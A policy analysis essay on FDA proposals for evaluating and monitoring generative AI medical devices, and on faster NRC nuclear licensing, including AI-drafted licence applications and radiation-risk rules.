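The FDA suggests a "competency-based" approach to assessing generative devices, similar to the way doctors are assessed. It reasons that no test can cover everything people might ask such a device, just as no medical exam can cover every patient a doctor will meet. Doctors therefore pass exams, work under supervision and are reassessed later. The approach would apply to the finished device, not the foundation model inside it.

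The exams would be benchmarks, or standard sets of test cases, covering up to ten abilities. These include recognising an emergency, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, staying within the intended use when a user tries to manipulate the device, and answering consistently when a question is reworded. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that manufacturers would set the scope, scoring and pass marks in advance. The graders would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the foundation model's developer, but they could be language models. Since models from different companies often make the same mistakes, clinicians should also check a sample of an AI grader's decisions, including answers it passed.

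The FDA would then want "clinical confirmation" that the device works in realistic conditions. It describes five approaches, each with a different gap.

| Approach | What happens | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes stored information from real patients | How patients would answer the device's own questions |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs during real care, but staff don't see its output | Whether staff would follow a wrong answer |
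| Standardised patients | Trained actors describe symptoms to the device | Problems that nobody wrote into the script |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's output on real cases | Errors that clinicians also make or find persuasive |
| Prospective study | Patients receive care with the device, sometimes in a randomised trial | Rare harms, and the effects of later updates |

Some devices would not need a prospective study. Where a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or a typical clinician in practice. A typical clinician is a fair standard for patients who would otherwise see one.

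The comparison with doctors has limits. A person who can dose ten drugs safely probably has enough sense to be careful with the eleventh, which is partly why exams work. AI's performance can be less consistent. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), which is mainly about nuclear regulation, cites a study in which small changes in the wording of medical questions cut models' accuracy by up to 38%. Newer models may be steadier, and the FDA's consistency tests are designed to find this weakness. A faulty device can also harm patients in thousands of clinics at once. However, a manufacturer can test a device on 10,000 simulated patients, which no medical school could do with a student before graduation.

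Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. In her view, the FDA skipped the earlier question of how a manufacturer should write requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Engineers have the same trouble specifying what a runway looks like. Without requirements, it's hard to justify a pass mark of 90% rather than 95%.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

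The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks and rely more on monitoring once the device is in use. To monitor a device, manufacturers might periodically repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a premarket study tests one version on one group of patients, and that a small company may run out of money before it can sell anything. Monitoring covers the current version and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics would benefit commercially if more companies sought clearance, but its point about versions is sound and also applies to trials such as EDITH.

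The value of this trade depends on how quickly monitoring would find a fault. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations with patients a month and gives dangerous advice in one in 2,000, or about 50 a month. If clinicians review a random 1% of conversations, there is a 61% chance that they see no dangerous advice in the first month. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, they would need to review about 6,000 conversations, which would take six months. By then, about 300 conversations would have contained dangerous advice.

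The clinicians could instead review 6,000 conversations with actors or simulated patients before the chatbot went on sale. This would take about as much of their time and put nobody at risk. Simulated patients might not ask what real ones would, so the manufacturer would still need to monitor the chatbot after it went on sale. But it shouldn't wait until then to look for faults it could find beforehand with similar effort.

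The calculation leaves out the people a good chatbot would help during those months. It also depends on someone carrying out the reviews. Computer-aided mammography spread for years without an adequate comparison, and the recall studies show how little a regulator learns from faults that companies happen to report. If the FDA accepts the trade, it should make continued sale depend on the monitoring results and decide in advance which results would stop sales.

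Lenz notes that older FDA guidance already allows data collected after sale to fill some gaps in the evidence for other devices, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on such data.

### What industry, clinicians and patients told the FDA

The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society reports in *GenAI* that the FDA received more than 500 comments offering conflicting advice. Many of the disagreements are about who should carry the burden of proof.

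The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and foundation model providers, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that if a small difference in position leads to a much heavier burden, companies will design products around the boundary instead of the risk. The Chamber also objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general ability like a person's. It would prefer tests of specific tasks under the intended conditions of use. Testing specific tasks is a good approach, although a chatbot's users may not keep to the listed tasks.

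The Chamber also opposes treating devices for patients as riskier by default. It gives the example of a tool that collects information for a future appointment, which is much less dangerous than one that tells a patient to change a dose today. The FDA is more cautious about devices for patients because patients can't easily check an output. Both points are consistent with a rule based on whether a qualified person will see the output before anyone acts on it, and how often such people catch errors.

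Groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of their products, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The evidence on automation bias partly supports them, since it would be unfair to make doctors liable for errors that most doctors miss. But a developer can't see everything that happens in a particular hospital. Epic's sepsis model needed very different alarm thresholds in Michigan and Atlanta, so hospitals also need some duty to check. The American Medical Association, in *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*, calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

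*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients also commented. They have reasons to want both speed and caution. Someone who can't get an appointment may be better off with an imperfect chatbot than with no advice, but also has no doctor to notice when the chatbot is wrong.

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over a device that does a doctor's job. US states license doctors, while the FDA regulates products. A device that diagnoses and prescribes by itself would either fall under both systems or fit neither well.

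According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has separately proposed that Congress create specific rules for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves. He thinks these models should neither count as commercial devices nor go unregulated. Three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan. A hospital that builds its own model can fit it to its own patients, which helps with problems like the sepsis thresholds. However, the hospital would then be developer, user and probably evaluator at once, and it would have fewer patients in whom a rare fault could show up. Any special rules should therefore include an outside check and a way for hospitals to pool their results.

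### Facts and risk in the device dispute

Researchers could settle several of these disagreements by measuring whether benchmark scores predict how a device performs with patients, how often supervisors catch its errors, and how long monitoring takes to find faults deliberately planted in a test system. The FDA could also compare devices that entered the market with more evidence to those that entered with less, if it recorded how much hospitals used each one.

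Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the results. In the chatbot example, some people would accept 300 dangerous conversations if the product also prevented 1,000 serious delays in treatment. Others would not, particularly if the people harmed were not the people helped. Whether developers or doctors should pay for an error is also partly a question of fairness. When a company argues that premarket studies are too expensive, the FDA should treat this as a reason to shift some of the risk to early users, not as evidence that the device is safe.

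### The 18-month limit on reactor decisions

On 23 May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to set an 18-month limit for final decisions on applications to build and operate new reactors. Guerra and Khlaaf point out that the limit covers every type of reactor, including designs with no safety record. The NRC's review of digital controls at the Limerick plant took more than twice as long.

The time limit doesn't by itself lower the standard for a licence. NRC rules still require applicants to provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. If the staff still have doubts after 17 months, they can recommend refusal. They might also concentrate on the most dangerous systems and spend less time on the rest, which could make the review better or worse. The danger is that they feel pressure to approve, which Guerra and Khlaaf think is likely because a February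 2025 order gave the White House budget office oversight of formerly independent regulators.

Some developers can at first avoid NRC licensing through a pilot programme for test reactors run by the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power and funds much of its development. If a developer later applies to the NRC with a design the department has approved, the NRC will focus its review on new risks and safety issues. This avoids duplicated work, but it also makes a second, independent reviewer less likely to catch an error in the department's review.

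The May order also told the NRC to reconsider how it regulates radiation. Most regulators assume that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is completely safe. They also require plants to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", taking cost into account. Critics say there is little evidence of harm at doses below 100 millisieverts. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that international scientific bodies have considered the alternatives and still recommend the proportional model.

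The difference is hard to measure directly. Suppose 100,000 people each receive one extra millisievert. Under the proportional model, with a risk of fatal cancer of roughly 5% per sievert (1,000 millisieverts), the expected number of extra deaths is

100,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 5.

If there is a threshold above one millisievert, the number of extra cancer deaths is zero. Roughly 20,000 of these people would die of cancer anyway, and chance could easily change that total by 100, so counting deaths wouldn't show which model is right. Regulators have to rely on evidence from higher doses and from biology, then decide which mistake they would rather risk. A change to the radiation rules, unlike a deadline, could alter how much risk the public has to accept.

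### AI-drafted licence applications

In a presentation, Microsoft called licensing "the single biggest bottleneck" for new nuclear projects. It is working with Lloyd's Register, which sets safety standards for ships, on software that would let engineers "draft new permitting documents more quickly" for reactors at sea. Westinghouse has trained a model on its own nuclear data, and the company Atomic Canyon is working with national laboratories. American Nuclear Society's *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* links the laboratories' projects to the new deadlines.

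The Department of Energy reports the clearest result in Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), from a test with the company Everstar. Everstar's tool, Gordian, searches source documents and drafts text that cites them. It produced a 208-page chapter of a licence application in about a day, which the department estimates would normally take a team four to six weeks. An expert who reviewed the chapter found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft.

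The saving in drafting time is impressive, but it doesn't show how long a finished chapter would take. A reviewer who spent 20 minutes on each page would need about 69 hours, or nearly nine working days, before anyone corrected a mistake. The department compared Gordian with an estimate rather than a second team, and Nuclear News gives no count of errors. Most of the time is also saved before the company applies, so it would help the NRC meet its 18-month limit only if the applications were clearer.

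The department did identify one kind of error, in which Gordian sometimes confused safety limits with operating ranges. Suppose operators normally keep a reactor's coolant between 700 and 750 °C, and the safety analysis requires it to stay below 850 °C. If the application gave 750 °C as the safety limit, the plant might shut down needlessly. If it gave 850 °C as the top of the normal range, operators could run the plant with no margin. Both numbers would be in the source documents, so a reviewer who only checked the citations could miss the mistake.

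The department says that Gordian can find missing or inconsistent information that several human reviews might miss. It plans a separate tool to record and resolve such discrepancies. That could be very useful as an additional check. But if the NRC used a similar model to review applications that AI had drafted, both models might miss the same errors.

### Whether writing the analysis is part of the safety work

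Guerra and Khlaaf's main objection would apply even to error-free drafts. In their view, companies prepare licence documents so that "those responsible for the risks should understand and control them". Engineers look for hazards, estimate their likelihood, compare possible designs and explain why the chosen one is safe, and the document records what they learned.

Suppose an engineer has to describe what happens if a cooling pump fails. She starts to write that a backup pump will take over, checks where it gets its power, and finds that both pumps depend on the same cable. The company moves the cable. If an AI had drafted the passage from another plant's documents, it might have written a convincing paragraph about the backup pump, and no one would have noticed the shared cable.

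Guerra and Khlaaf both support nuclear energy. Guerra says it is safe "because we make it safe", through the time people spend on licensing and learning from failures, according to AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*. The institute, where Khlaaf is head AI scientist, goes further in *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* and calls for a federal ban on generative AI in nuclear permitting.

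The department's test partly answers this objection. Experts had written the safety analyses that Gordian worked from, so they had presumably done the thinking already, and the tool rearranged it into the form the NRC requires. Some licensing work is also fairly clerical, such as listing which permits a project needs. But the department eventually wants to use the same approach to produce preliminary safety analyses, and the objection is much stronger there because documents of that kind supplied the human thinking in the test.

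Guerra and Khlaaf's evidence about accuracy is weaker. They cite a 2024 test in which leading models answered fewer than half of short factual questions correctly, and contrast this with the 95% to 99% reliability they say nuclear systems need. Those models are old and had to answer from memory, while Gordian looks things up. A quiz score also measures something different from a pump's failure rate. Guerra and Khlaaf expect careful review to take longer than writing without AI, but they base this on a study of programmers who used tools from early 2025.

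Guerra and Khlaaf's point about the lack of direct evidence is better supported. In a March 2025 review, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman found no study of how automating safety arguments affects the people who supervise the work, and warned that the change "might set the human up to fail". Guerra and Khlaaf also worry about security, since a tool that drafts safety documents may need sensitive design data, and an attacker who corrupted the tool could make an unsafe plant look safe.

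Researchers could test the central claim by giving several teams of engineers the description of a plant with hidden flaws, such as the shared cable. Half the teams would write the safety analysis themselves, and half would review an AI draft. The researchers would count the flaws each team found, then question its members about the plant without letting them consult the document. If the teams with AI did as well in less time, the case for a ban would be weak. Until someone has tried this, companies should use AI only to reformat analyses that people have already done and to look for inconsistencies.

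### The AI race as a reason to accept more risk

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and her colleague Sarah Myers West argue more broadly that elected officials, regulators and experts should decide how much risk the public must accept from a dangerous technology. They say AI companies and their supporters are using talk of an arms race to take over that decision and replace established safety methods with vaguer ones.

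The government's May 2025 orders support part of this. One refers to "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence" and calls for ten large reactors to be under construction by 2030. Another directs the Department of Energy to treat AI data centres at its sites as critical defence facilities. The race is clearly one reason for the hurry, but probably not the only one, because nuclear companies were complaining about slow licensing long before they had AI companies as customers.

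It is less clear that regulators already accept more risk. A shorter review might lead the NRC to approve a more dangerous plant, or it might only remove waiting time. Investigators could test this by comparing how many safety problems staff find per application before and after the change, and checking how many more emerge during construction.

The AI race is also a poor reason to rush nuclear reviews if the goal is more power within two years. AI companies have asked for 5 to 50 additional gigawatts by 2028. A large reactor produces about one gigawatt, and Guerra and Khlaaf say that developing one often takes 10 to 20 years, so a new reactor would miss that date even if it were licensed instantly. Faster decisions could still matter for power in the 2030s and for replacing coal and gas plants.

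| Disputed point | What evidence could help to settle | What people would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The 18-month limit | Whether shorter reviews miss more problems | How many missed problems earlier power would justify |
| AI-drafted analyses | Whether engineers find fewer flaws and understand the plant less well | How large a loss of understanding to allow |
| Radiation rules | How harmful low doses are, within limits | Which way to err while that remains uncertain |
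| The AI race | Whether faster licensing would supply AI companies in time | Whether a national lead in AI justifies more risk for people near a plant |

The last decision also depends on who benefits. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that people accepted nuclear risks in return for low-carbon electricity for their homes. If a reactor supplies only a data centre, its neighbours bear much the same risk without receiving the power. A government could still approve the reactor if it considers the data centre important enough, but it should say openly that this is why it is asking those neighbours to accept the risk.
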